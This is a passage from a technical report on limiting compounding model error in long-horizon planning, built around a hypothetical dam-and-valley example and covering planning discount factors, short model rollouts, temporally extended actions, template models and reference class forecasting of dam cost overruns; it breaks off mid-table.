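Pham and colleagues collected training data by saving a conversation at some point, making the same move 50 times from there, and recording what the other parties, all language models, did. In a simulated marketplace, an agent using predictions learned from this data obtained an average benefit of 273 for its customer, or 244 when it considered only the most likely reply. An agent without the predictions obtained 180. Across five settings, two of them absent from the training data, the method scored best on 13 of 15 measures.

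Pham and colleagues say they haven't tested whether this carries over to people. Another language model judged many of the outcomes, such as how well a mediator had done. Fifty trials can also miss rare replies. A reply with a 1% chance is absent from about 60% of sets of fifty trials, and over many conversations, or many years, a rare reply may decide how things turn out. The estimates for the end of the conversation are also limited because they assume that the agent keeps choosing its moves without the model's help.

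Even so, Pham and colleagues could return to the same moment and try again, which no planner can do with a real society. The planner can look at other valleys, but those differ in their laws, wealth and geography. Fifty years of monthly data from one valley gives only 600 records, which may include just one dam and one new water law.

The rules of a society, unlike the physics of air, can also change while the model is running. People also respond to predictions, which the weather does not. If the planner announces that the valley will prosper, more families may move there.

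Societies have a few exact balances like those ACE2 enforces for air and water. For example, next year's population equals this year's plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures. A world model can apply that equation at every step so that people don't drop out of its totals by error, but it still needs estimates of the birth rate in 2070 and of who will want to live below a dam.

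## Do shorter horizons or larger time steps reduce the damage from model error?

A model of a valley and its people can't be expected to stay accurate for fifty years, so engineers try to depend less on its distant predictions. A planner can plan over a shorter period, stop its rollouts early and estimate the rest, or cover the fifty years in fewer, longer steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* finds that several such remedies help but none eliminates compounding error.

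### Planning with a lower γ

So far this report has used a single discount factor, γ, both to set how much later outcomes matter and to compute a policy. An engineer can instead use a separate value for each purpose. The *evaluation γ* is part of the standard for judging the policy, and the *planning γ* is a program setting used to compute it.

With a perfect model, the only benefit of lowering the planning γ is shorter computing time, and the policy gets somewhat worse. But Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when a planner estimates its model from limited data, a lower planning γ can produce a better policy, even when judged by the higher evaluation γ.

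For example, suppose the dam's operator can either run the turbines this month, worth 5 points, or hold the water back, worth nothing now. From next month on, the fishery downstream will be either healthy, worth 1 point a month forever, or dead. At an evaluation γ of 0.99 per month, a healthy fishery is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99 points. In truth, the fishery has a 50% chance of surviving either way, so the operator should run the turbines.

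The planner doesn't have this information, so it uses the survival rates from five past cases of each action as its model. If the fishery survived three times out of five after holding back and twice out of five after running the turbines, the modeled survival rate is 20 percentage points higher for holding back. At γ = 0.99, that difference is worth 19.8 points, far more than the 5 points from the turbines. Holding back will lead by at least one case in 38% of such data sets by chance.

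With a planning γ of 0.9, a healthy fishery is worth only 9 points, and each extra case in favour of holding back now adds 1.8. Holding back therefore looks better only if it leads by at least three cases, which happens in 5.5% of data sets. The average loss, judged at a γ of 0.99, falls from 1.9 points to 0.3.

The same setting does harm if the long-term effect is real. Suppose holding the water back raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60%. Holding back is then the better choice by 4.9 points, but a planner with γ = 0.9 chooses it only about 10% of the time, compared with 50% at γ = 0.99.

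Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit as protection against *overfitting*, or fitting the accidents of a particular data set. With ten states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. At a planning γ of 0, only the policy that takes the higher immediate score in every state can be the best, whatever the model predicts (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies could be the best under some model. When γ is close to 1, at least 256 could be, unless every state offers the top score. A planner with a low γ therefore has fewer policies that it could wrongly choose.

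The number of candidate policies can't fall as γ rises, because any world has a slower version in which nothing happens in a certain share of the steps. A more patient planner in the slower world ranks policies exactly as a less patient planner does in the original.

Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss. Write γₑ for the evaluation γ and γ for the planning γ, and let R be the highest score possible in one step. With n observations of every action in every state, the loss from using the planner's policy instead of the best one is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than

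R·(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2·S·A·N/δ)/(2n))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the number of policies that could be the best at γ. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead. It equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γₑ) and 1/(1 − γ), and disappears when they are equal. The second term is the cost of the inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

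Suppose a problem has ten states and two actions, with an evaluation γ of 0.99 and δ = 5%, and all 1,024 policies are candidates. With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 10 steps. With a million, it is lowest at about 96 steps. So the best horizon in this formula grows with the square root of the amount of data. The bound is a poor guarantee, because even at its lowest point with 10,000 observations it allows a loss of 95 points out of 100.

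The experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and fixed the evaluation γ at 0.99. For each problem, they drew data sets of 5 to 50 runs, each with ten random actions, fitted a model to each set, and tried planning γ's from 0 to 0.99. The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and rose with the amount of data. Even 0.65 gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the evaluation γ. Each action in these problems led at random to one of five states, so its effects faded quickly, much faster than a dam's would, and a short-sighted planner missed little.

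The same pattern appeared in a search program that had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. The best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning γ by cross-validation. The engineer fits a model to part of the data, computes a policy at each candidate γ, and scores those policies at the evaluation γ in a second model fitted to the rest. In their tests, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size. Cross-validation would be less reliable for the dam, because if none of the records cover an old, silted reservoir, neither model will penalize a policy that produces one.

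Lower discount factors have also helped programs that learn without a world model. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on three puzzles of up to 2,000 steps, such as visiting fifteen places as quickly as possible. The goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward, but PPO, a standard learning algorithm, achieved higher totals on all three puzzles when it trained with a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, the total varied so much between runs that it was hard for the program to estimate.

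Li and colleagues then changed PPO to estimate the variance of the total as well as its average, so that it learned more cautiously from highly variable states. Trained without discounting, this version matched or beat the discounted one on every puzzle. It was clearly better when each place had its own deadline and the robot had to plan the order of its visits. Discounting had made up for a weakness in the training method, which this change fixed directly.

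### What a short horizon leaves out

A lower planning γ reduces the influence of distant predictions, whether or not they are correct. Suppose skipping the yearly flushing of silt saves 0.1 points a month but blocks the dam's outlets in year 40, losing 200 points. Discounted at 3% a year, the savings total about 28 points and the loss is 59, so the operator should flush. With a planning γ of 0.99 per month, the savings total 9.8 points and the loss is only 1.6, so the planner skips the flushing. A planner that counts only the first ten years also skips it, because the blockage falls outside its horizon, and a perfect model of the silt would not change either planner's decision.

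How much a planner loses by using a short horizon therefore depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied this loss for planners with accurate models. They found that certain properties of the scores and of the way states change limit it. The silt example has neither kind of property, since the damage is large and the silt stays until someone flushes it out.

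### Ending a rollout with a value function

A planner can instead keep the high γ, stop each rollout after H steps, and let a value function, V, stand in for the rest:

γ·r(s₁) + … + γᴴ·r(s_H) + γᴴ·V(s_H)

Programs usually learn V by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next one. When the valley moves from state s to state s′, the program computes a target, γ(r(s′) + V(s′)), and moves V(s) part of the way towards it:

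V(s) ← V(s) + α[γ(r(s′) + V(s′)) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move.

For example, let a reservoir go from some silt to heavy silt to a blocked outlet, which costs 100 points and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the program learns as follows:

| | V(some silt) | V(heavy silt) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 0 | 0 |
| After one run | 0 | −45 |
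| After two runs | −20.25 | −67.5 |
| After three runs | −40.5 | −78.75 |
| After many runs | −81 | −90 |

In the first run, the program leaves "some silt" before it has learned anything bad about "heavy silt", so only the estimate for "heavy silt" changes. The estimate for "some silt" changes in the second run. In a chain of 480 months, it would take 480 runs in this order to change the first month's estimate, although programs can speed this up by replaying their records backwards. The program still can't learn about the blockage unless a real or simulated run contains one.

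*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the best-known method that combines short rollouts with learned values. The program acts in the real environment, records what happens, and fits a group of models to the records. It then starts short rollouts from randomly chosen recorded states. A standard algorithm learns a policy and a value function from the simulated steps, and the program returns to the real environment to collect more data. Because rollouts can start late in a recorded run, the program can practise the 900th step of a task without predicting the 899 before it.

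On a simulated four-legged robot task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did after 3 million without a model. For a one-legged hopping robot, lengthening rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were reasonably accurate but produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues found little model exploitation. Policies scored about as well on the real task as in the model, probably because short rollouts leave few errors to exploit.

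"When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) first derives an error bound that is lowest with rollouts of zero steps, which would mean not using the model at all. The paper then measures how well the model predicts the results of new policies and finds that its errors grow more slowly than the bound assumed. A revised bound based on these measurements allows longer rollouts.

MBPO's method is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that train on 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, with the real ones as a check on the model's bias. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which policies trained with a one-step model did best on most of nine tasks with rollouts of only one or two steps.

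For the dam, the value function V would mostly move the long-range error from the model to V. After a five-year rollout discounted at 3% a year, V still has 86% of its weight. If V is 100 points too high for a reservoir that nobody has flushed, the plan's total is 86 points too high, even if the model is accurate for those five years.

The planner also needs a way to learn V. A chess program can play millions of games to the end and learn which positions lead to defeat. The dam planner has no completed fifty-year runs of its own valley, and no recorded states from year forty where a short rollout could start. It could learn V from older dams elsewhere, if they are similar enough, or from long rollouts of its own model. But long rollouts would give V the compounding errors that the short rollouts were meant to avoid.

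### When longer rollouts do better

The best rollout length can vary by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used temporal-difference learning to estimate how much model error builds up around each state, and shortened the planning horizon where that error was large. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extended MBPO with a method for estimating where the model is reliable.

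Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, took this much further. Their program, NEUBAY, learns only from existing records, without trying anything in the real environment. It trains 100 models on the same records. Each rollout uses one model throughout and stops when the 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. The policy bases each action on everything that has happened so far in the rollout, so it can learn to infer which kind of world it is in and adapt.

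In 21 of 23 tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some tasks at least 512. The longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at lower levels of disagreement, performance often fell sharply. On twelve tests with simulated walking robots, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level, the average fell from 80 to 23 with the strictest limit on disagreement.

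The short rollouts failed because the value function, V, gave values that were far too high. A program that can't test its choices tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated, and temporal-difference learning then passes the overestimate on to earlier states. In a longer rollout, more of the total comes from the model's predicted scores and less from V. At γ = 0.99, V has 95% of its weight after 5 steps and 0.6% after 512.

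The average score on the walking tests also rose with the number of models, from 66 with five to 72 with twenty and 80 with a hundred. Ni and colleagues also limited how far a model could move the predicted state in a single step, by rescaling the signals inside the network. In one test without this limit, the predictions began to diverge after about ten steps.

NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading cautious methods, which penalize unfamiliar actions. The best of those methods averaged 84 on the walking tests. NEUBAY achieved the best score yet on 7 of 33 data sets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did worst where the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour, and in a set of maze tasks it averaged 29, compared with 65 for the best rival that used a model.

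Tang and colleagues also obtained better robot policies from longer rollouts, within the range they tested. Their robots earned a reward only for completing a task, and longer rollouts probably reached completion more often, which gave the policy rewards to learn from.

These results contradict the general advice to keep rollouts short. A short rollout is safer only if the value function at its end is more reliable than further model predictions. For a dam, the value function may well be less reliable, because there is almost no data on the later decades.

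NEUBAY's safeguards would help the dam planner less than they helped the robots. If the records leave out silt, all 100 models will too, and their predictions will agree even as silt fills the reservoir. If the models do detect that the valley has become unlike anything on record, the rollout stops, perhaps in year 8, and the planner again needs a value function for the remaining 42 years. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each data set by testing finished policies in the true environment, as is common in this research. The dam planner can't do this, because each test would take fifty years.

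### Larger steps

A planner can also reach year 50 with fewer predictions. To do that, it needs actions that last longer than a month.

An *option* is a course of action defined by the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. One option for the dam might start when the silt reaches a certain depth, open the lower sluices during each flood, and end when the outlets are clear. A model of this option predicts the state of the valley when the option ends and the total score collected on the way, without predicting each month in between.

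*Forecaster* (Jiralerspong, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2023) tested a long-step model on a simulated four-legged robot. One part of the program picked a goal every eight steps, and another moved the legs to reach it. The model predicted where the robot would be eight steps later, so the program could compare several sequences of goals before choosing one. In a medium-sized maze, the program learned from less experience than a similar one without the long-step model, but in a small maze it had no advantage.

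An option can also make the future easier to predict. Gürtler and Martius (2025), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, trained a robot's skills and its long-step model together. They rewarded each skill for ending where the model had predicted, and trained the model on where the skill actually ended. Each skill uses its starting point and how long it has been running to correct its course when something pushes the robot aside. Without that information, performance in one maze fell by about 45%.

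The resulting planner, SPlaTES, planned up to 1,400 steps ahead. In the main comparison, only SPlaTES did well in mazes where the robot had to move away from its goal for a long time to get around a wall. Gürtler and Martius then trained an ordinary agent, which combines short rollouts with a value function, on experience from SPlaTES's skills. In the largest maze, this agent was again short-sighted, although its training data included successful routes.

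Adjusting a dam's sluices can work like these skills. If the operators adjust them every day to keep the reservoir at a target level, a model can predict the level in five years quite well without predicting the rain. This doesn't help the model predict the price of electricity or future water laws, because the operators don't control those.

Chatterjee and Khardon (2025), in *Improving planning and MBRL with temporally-extended actions*, let the planner choose how long each action lasts. They tested this on problems including five versions of a puzzle in which an underpowered car has to cross several hills. An ordinary planner that planned 175 steps ahead solved one of the five. A planner that used variable durations and planned only 12 decisions ahead solved four in every trial and the fifth in 80% of trials.

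Both planners had the exact rules of the puzzle, so the benefit came from a smaller search and is not evidence about model error. If the dam's operators can open or close a sluice every month, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible schedules for fifty years, but with one decision every five years there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Chatterjee and Khardon also tested learned models, where long steps should reduce compounding error as well as the search. Three simulated walking robots did much better with variable durations, and a fourth did about as well as before in an eighth of the computing time. Performance did not improve on two robot-arm tasks that needed frequent adjustments.

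The discount factor has to match the longer step, and the scores within the step still need monthly weights. Otherwise, a flood in the step's first month will count the same as one in its last.

### Predicting how often each state occurs

Some models skip the steps altogether and predict how much time the valley will spend in each state. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced the basic version, the *successor representation*, in 1993. For a given policy, let M(s, x) be the expected number of future visits to state x when starting from s, with each visit discounted for its delay. The value of s is then

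V(s) = Σ M(s, x)·r(x)

where the sum runs over all states x.

In the earlier river example, the chance of high flow is 80% after a month of high flow and 30% after a month of low flow. At γ = 0.99 per month, M gives about 59.8 discounted months of high flow if the river starts high, and 58.8 if it starts low. If each month of high flow causes 2 points of flood damage, the totals are about 120 and 118 points. If the damage per month later doubles, the planner can double these totals without running new predictions.

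A program can learn M by temporal-difference learning, using a count of visits in place of the score. It then never has to feed a predicted state back into a model, but it still has difficulty with states missing from its data, as it would with any value function. M also holds for only one policy, so if the operators start to flush the silt more often, the frequencies change and the program has to learn them again.

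### Six hundred steps or ten

Suppose one model covers the dam's life in 600 monthly steps and another in 10 five-year steps. The five-year model chains far fewer predictions, but each one is harder to make.

If existing errors grow at the same rate in both models, the models can be compared over a single five-year period. The five-year model has the lower error bound if its one-step error is smaller than the monthly model's bound after 60 steps. With a monthly error of 0.01, the monthly model's bound is 0.6 if errors neither grow nor shrink (L = 1), 3.5 if they grow by 5% a month, and 0.19 if they shrink by 5% a month. The faster errors grow, the larger the five-year model's one-step error can be while still giving the lower bound.

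The better choice also depends on whether the monthly errors are all in the same direction. Random errors mostly cancel, typically leaving only about 0.08 after 60 months, so a five-year model has to be much more accurate to do better. Errors in the same direction, such as those from leaving out silt, add up to 0.6. A five-year model is also less likely to leave out silt, because it fills only 0.1% of the reservoir per month but 6% over five years.

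The main obstacle to using larger time steps is a lack of data. The 600 monthly records from one valley contain only 10 separate five-year steps. Allowing the periods to overlap raises the count to 541, but neighbouring periods share 59 of their 60 months, so the extra ones add little information. Gürtler and Martius also list scarce training data for the long-step model as a limitation of SPlaTES, even though they could keep collecting more.

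People's actions during the five years also have to be predictable. A monthly model can be run step by step on any sequence of sluice settings, but a five-year model learns what usually happened under the operators in its records. If new operators follow different rules, its predictions may be wrong even if the river is the same. An option avoids this by fixing the policy for the whole step, provided the operators follow it.

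The long-step model must also predict the total score within each step, because some events leave no trace at the end of it. A flood in month 17 can kill people and be gone by month 60. If the model predicts only the final water level, the planner will never count those deaths.

Changing the step length doesn't make an unstable process predictable. Gürtler and Martius point out that predicting several steps ahead directly can improve accuracy in some environments, but can't solve this problem. If a small political accident in year 2 decides which water law passes in year 5, a model with a five-year step can at best give each possible law a probability.

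A model can also predict a whole sequence at once, which keeps the monthly detail without feeding each month's prediction into the next. *Reinforcement Learning* tested a model of this kind, based on the diffusion technique used in many image generators, and its errors grew less than those of the one-step models. But for the dam, such a model would need training sequences that last for decades.

### Replanning

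A planner rarely has to follow its first plan to the end. In *model predictive control*, it makes a plan, carries out the first action, observes what happened, and plans again from the new state. SPlaTES does this on two timescales, making small corrections at every step and choosing a new skill when the current one ends.

Each observation replaces a predicted state with a measured one, so errors in everything the planner can measure fall to nearly zero. With a monthly error of 0.01 and L = 1, a planner that replans every year sets the sluices using predictions that are off by at most 0.12, while predictions for a plan that runs unchanged for fifty years can be off by up to 6. Observations can also improve the model. After five years, surveys of the reservoir floor would show that silt is collecting, even if nobody had thought to include it in the model.

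The planner, however, decides whether to build only once, before any of these observations exist. The rollouts for that decision should at least include the later corrections, by using a policy that adjusts operations to the silt instead of following a fixed schedule. Otherwise the planner will underestimate the value of a dam whose operators can adapt.

Replanning also works only if earlier decisions left something to adjust. Suppose that outlets low enough to flush out silt add 10 points to the cost of the wall. A planner with a ten-year horizon leaves them out, since the silt does no serious damage in that time. If it replans every year, it first considers the year-40 blockage in year 30, when three decades of silt have built up and the wall has no outlets to flush it out.

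## When can templates replace step-by-step simulation?

Even with shorter horizons and longer steps, the planner still predicts the valley's future one step at a time. It could instead use a *template*, a reusable pattern with a few free parameters, and fit those parameters to the valley rather than simulating it in detail.

Three established techniques fit the description "template-based approximation", which isn't itself a standard term. Template models, from probability theory, apply the same local rule to every month and every town. Outcome templates predict how a project will end from how similar projects ended. Template polyhedra come from formal verification, where researchers try to prove that a system can't reach a bad state. They enclose everything the system might do in a shape of fixed form. Of the three, only outcome templates don't need a model of the individual steps.

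### One rule for six hundred months

Suppose the dam planner tracks the river's flow, the silt, the water level, the price of electricity and the population, each at one of four levels, and the sluices are open or shut. The valley has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states. For each state and sluice setting, a full table of transition probabilities has 1,023 free entries, because the probabilities must sum to 1. That makes about 2.1 million numbers to estimate, or 1.26 billion if every month has its own table.

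A *two-slice dynamic Bayesian network*, one of the template models in the textbook by Koller and Friedman, *Probabilistic Graphical Models*, needs far fewer. It covers one month and the next, and lists only the direct influences on each variable:

| Next month's … | depends on this month's … | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | flow | 12 |
| Silt | silt, flow, sluices | 96 |
| Water level | water level, flow, sluices | 96 |
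| Electricity price | price | 12 |
| Population | population, price | 48 |

The total is 264. Six hundred monthly records could give rough estimates of many of these numbers, but could not fill a table of 2.1 million entries.

The saving depends on the missing arrows and on two assumptions that Koller sets out in her lecture slides. Next month's state depends on the past only through this month's state (the Markov assumption), and the same rule holds in every month (time invariance). Given a starting state, the planner copies the two-slice network 600 times and gets a network of 3,005 variables.

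A single rule can also be reused across objects. In a teaching example of Koller's, a student's grade depends on the student's intelligence and the course's difficulty, and one rule covers every pairing of student and course. Similarly, one rule for how towns grow could cover all ten towns in the valley. The records from all ten would then help to estimate the same 48 numbers, and an eleventh town would add no more to estimate. Koller explains that in the *plate model*, the simplest notation for this, a variable can't depend on an object that isn't part of its own description. A town's growth therefore can't depend on the growth of the town upstream.

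A template model makes each prediction easier to learn, but the planner still has to apply it 600 times, once for each month. Boyen and Koller's theorem about fading errors helps only where the effects of past states fade over time. Because the template is reused, an error in its rule for silt also recurs every month.

Language models can now write such rules. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) used one to propose "laws" as short pieces of code, based on a single run through a survival game. Each law has a condition and an effect. A law about zombies, for example, applies only when a zombie is present and predicts only its movement. The program combines the laws' predictions, giving less weight to laws that fit the record badly. The combined laws predicted the game better than a strong competing method in 16 of 23 scenarios, and simulating several strategies with them showed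 which were better. But the program had access to the game's full state, which isn't possible in a real valley.

A language model can also reduce the number of actions the planner simulates. With 100 possible actions at each of ten decisions, there are 10²⁰ plans. If the planner considers only five sensible actions at each decision, there are fewer than 10 million. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used a language model in this way for a robot arm that moves blocks on a table. The model selected actions likely to achieve their purpose and predicted the results of only those. This earned higher rewards than using the language model as a full world model.

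However, the selection has to be right. The search failed badly when Khetarpal and colleagues gave it a perfect simulator but wrong information about which actions were possible. If the filter leaves dredging off the list, the dam planner will never find out that dredging would have saved the reservoir, even if its model of silt is good.

### How similar dams turned out

Engineers usually estimate the cost of a dam by adding up the costs of the concrete, tunnels and turbines. Psychologists call this the *inside view*, and it tends to produce estimates that are too low. The *outside view*, or *reference class forecasting*, bases the estimate on the outcomes of similar projects.

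In *Should we build more large dams?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) used a reference class of 245 dams in 65 countries, dating from 1934 to 2007, with walls more than 15 metres high. They compared each dam's actual cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, leaving out inflation and interest. Three in four dams went over budget. The median overrun was 27%, but the average was 96%, because one dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate. Eight in ten opened late, and the median delay was 1.7 years.

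The planner can use this distribution to find how much to add to a new estimate. Adding 26% gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 99% gives an 80% chance.

The dam loses 300 points at the start and then brings 1 point a month, and those monthly points are worth about 310 points at a discount rate of 3% a year. If 50 of the 300 points are the cost of building, a 26% cost overrun raises the initial loss to 313 points, and the dam is no longer worth building. Even without an overrun, a delay of 1.7 years would lower the value of the benefits to about 294 points, which is less than the initial loss.

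The outside view can account for causes that nobody thought of. Planners of the Chivor dam in Colombia made no allowance for changes in the exchange rate, but the peso fell and the cost rose by 32%. A simulation that leaves out the exchange rate repeats this mistake. A reference class of past dams includes some whose costs rose for such reasons, so a forecast based on it allows for them without modelling currencies or geology.

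It also leaves out most of what makes a dam unusual, so Ansar and colleagues added a regression to adjust the forecast for each case. For costs, the variables that mattered were the planned construction time and the country's long-term inflation rate. Each extra year of planned construction was associated with an overrun about 5 or 6 percentage points higher.

Diamer-Bhasha, a 4,500-megawatt dam in Pakistan, was officially due to open in 2021 after ten years of work. The regression predicted that it would open in 2027, and the reference class gave an 80% chance that it would open by 2028.

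The official plan and the outside view both gave dates that were too early, but the outside view was much closer. Pakistan's water and power authority now expects the generating units to start between October 2032 and April 2035, if it can secure the funding, according to Profit's *Wapda submits power evacuation plan for Diamer Basha Dam* (2026). A single dam can't show whether an 80% forecast was well calibrated, since one in five such forecasts should fail.

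The cost forecast is harder to check. Ansar and colleagues expected a 44% overrun in constant prices. Profit's *Cost of Diamer-Bhasha Dam escalates to Rs1.049bn; completion delayed by 22 months* (2024) reports a rise from 479 billion rupees to 1,049 billion since the approval in 2018, but that rise includes inflation, and the rupee had fallen from 105 to 278 to the dollar.

The project itself may also change. IANS's *Dispute over Pakistan's Diamer-Bhasha Dam exposes financing, implementation challenges* describes an October 2026 report that the government would drop the power plant and keep only the water storage. Pakistan's Power Division called the report "fake news". If the report is right, the forecast gives an opening date for a power plant that nobody will build.

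### Which dams belong in the class?

The dam industry strongly criticized the study. Ansar's team didn't publish its data, and Ansar told ENR, in *Critics counter Oxford research on viability of large dams*, that the team needed the data for further case studies. Adama Nombre, then president of the International Commission on Large Dams, argued in Water Power Magazine's *Oxford study on large dams* that the study's 245 dams misrepresented the world's 50,000. He also objected to an unnamed dam with a cost overrun of 5,000%.

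Without that one dam, the average would be about 76%, roughly 20 percentage points lower. Several critics said the study should have relied on the median. The median is right for a typical dam, but a planner that maximises its expected score needs the average, because rare disasters lower its score. However, with such a long tail, the average depends heavily on a few cases that outsiders can't check.

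Other critics said that the class went too far back, covering the Great Depression, a world war and several oil shocks. Ansar and colleagues had found no improvement in cost estimates over those seven decades. Two of the critics then collected newer data for *Cost and schedule overruns in large hydropower dams* (Plummer Braeckman, Disselhoff and Kirchherr, 2019), which found average cost overruns of 33% for projects since 2000, compared with 46% for earlier ones. Average delays were 18%, compared with 37%. Only the improvement in delays was statistically significant.

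A Boston University team compiled a wider class of 662 energy projects from 1936 to 2024 and found an average cost overrun of about 40%, Hurley reports in the university's account. The team's figure for hydropower was 36.7%, according to Power Magazine.

The choice among these classes can decide whether to build the dam, whose benefits are worth 310 points:

| Reference class | Average cost overrun | Initial loss with that overrun |
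|---|---|---|
| 245 large dams, 1934–2007 | 96% | 348 |
| The 40 North American dams among them | 11% | 306 |
| Hydropower projects, 1936–2024 | 37% | 318 |
| Large hydropower dams since 2000 | 33% | 317 |

Building looks worthwhile only when the forecast uses the North American class. Ansar and colleagues suspect that this class has misled real planners, since North American firms advised on three-quarters of the dams in their sample. A planner that searched many possible classes for the most favourable forecast would make the same mistake systematically. Having a language model choose the class wouldn't prevent this if the planner could query the model repeatedly.

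These overruns are also measured against different estimates. Plummer Braeckman and colleagues used the last estimate before construction, when much of the design is complete, while Ansar and colleagues used the estimate at the decision to build, which may come earlier. By the industry standard that Plummer Braeckman and colleagues cite, the final cost may be up to 100% above the earliest estimates but only about 15% above the last ones. The dam planner should use a class whose estimates were made at the same stage as its own estimate.

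A more basic objection is that a dam can be worth building even if it costs far more than planned. Julian Kirchherr, one of the critics, points out that dams can operate for a century. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a second fifty years of service would add about 69 points to the example, for a total of 379. That would justify the dam even if it cost 99% more than planned to build. But this argument requires a forecast of benefits, for which Ansar and colleagues had much less data. They cite the World Commission on Dams, which found that hydropower dams generated on average only 80% of their target in the first year.

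### Curves and scenarios

A template can also describe the path to an outcome. Many things grow quickly at first and then level off, including the number of homes with electricity and sometimes the population of a new town. The *logistic curve* describes such growth with three parameters:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)·e^(−rt))

Here N₀ is the starting size, r sets the speed of growth, and K is the ceiling. Suppose a town below the dam has 1,000 people and is growing by 9% a year. With a ceiling of 10,000 and r = 0.1, it will have about 1,550 people after five years. With a ceiling of 40,000 and a slightly lower r, it will have about 1,560. That difference is too small to measure reliably with a census, but after fifty years the predicted populations are 9,400 and 28,900. The planner has to estimate the ceiling from other data, such as the sizes of towns that have already stopped growing,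 so it again has to choose a reference class.

There are too few finished cases to make a class for whole societies. Climate researchers instead use five scenarios called the *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, which describe a turn towards sustainability, a continuation of past trends, rivalry between regions, deepening inequality, and rapid growth based on fossil fuels. Each has projections of population, education, urbanisation and income that fit its story. The dam planner could take a pathway's figures for the country, adjust them to the valley, and use them in place of its own predictions about society.

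The pathways have no official probabilities, so a planner can't average over them without adding its own. Suppose the dam scores 100 points better than no dam in four pathways but 500 points worse in the regional rivalry pathway, where a country upstream diverts the river. With equal weights, the dam is 20 points worse on average. If rivalry has a 10% chance, the dam is 40 points better. The planner can at least report that its answer changes when the chance of rivalry passes one in six.

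### Enclosing every possible path

Sriram Sankaranarayanan, Henny Sipma and Zohar Manna introduced template polyhedra in *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems Using Mathematical Programming* (2005). Their method tracks a set containing every state the system could be in. An exact description of this set can become very complicated after a few steps, so the user fixes the directions of its sides in advance, and the program calculates only how far out each side has to be.

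Suppose the valley has an upper and a lower reservoir with 50 units of water each. Every month, the operators move up to 1 unit from one to the other, and rain and evaporation change the upper one by up to 0.1 units. The simplest template is a box, with a lowest and a highest level for each reservoir. To update it, the program finds the lowest and highest levels that any state in the box could lead to. The upper reservoir's limits move outward by 1.1 units a month and the lower one's by 1 unit. A better template also limits the total, and those limits move by only 0.1 units a month because moving water between the reservoirs doesn't change the total.

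| Month | Upper reservoir | Lower reservoir | Total according to the box | Total with its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 36.8 to 63.2 | 38 to 62 | 74.8 to 125.2 | 98.8 to 101.2 |
| 40 | 6 to 94 | 10 to 90 | 16 to 184 | 96 to 104 |

If the valley floods when the total exceeds 110 units, the box can't rule out a flood from month 5 onward. The better template rules out a flood for 100 months under any sequence of pumping and rain within the stated limits, which no number of random rollouts could prove.

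The extra space in a box can compound from step to step. Suppose two quantities rise and fall in turn, such as fish and the birds that eat them. Each is measured as its distance from its usual level, and every step rotates the pair by 45° around the centre. After eight steps, the system is back where it started. But each rotated box sticks out of the old one at the corners, so the program has to draw a new box √2 times as wide. If the first box ran from −1 to 1, the box after eight steps runs from −16 to 16. Adding limits in the two diagonal directions removes the problem, because a 45° rotation only swaps the axes with the diagonals.

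Sometimes one calculation can replace all 600 steps. Suppose the reservoir's distance from its target level shrinks by 10% each month, and the weather then adds or removes at most 1 unit. If the distance is at most 10 now, it will be at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 next month, and the same holds for every later month. Verification researchers call the set of levels within 10 units of the target an *invariant*, because a reservoir that starts in the set stays in it. The proof covers all fifty years, provided the rule and the limit on the weather continue to hold. Silt has no such invariant unless the operators flush it out, and nobody can state a reliable limit on how far the water law might change.

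### A fixed error or a growing one

An outcome template never feeds its predictions back into itself, so its misfit doesn't compound. That gives it an advantage over long spans. Suppose a template is always off by 0.3, while a rollout has a one-step error of 0.01. How soon the template wins depends on what happens to the rollout's errors:

| Errors in the rollout | The template is more accurate after |
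|---|---|
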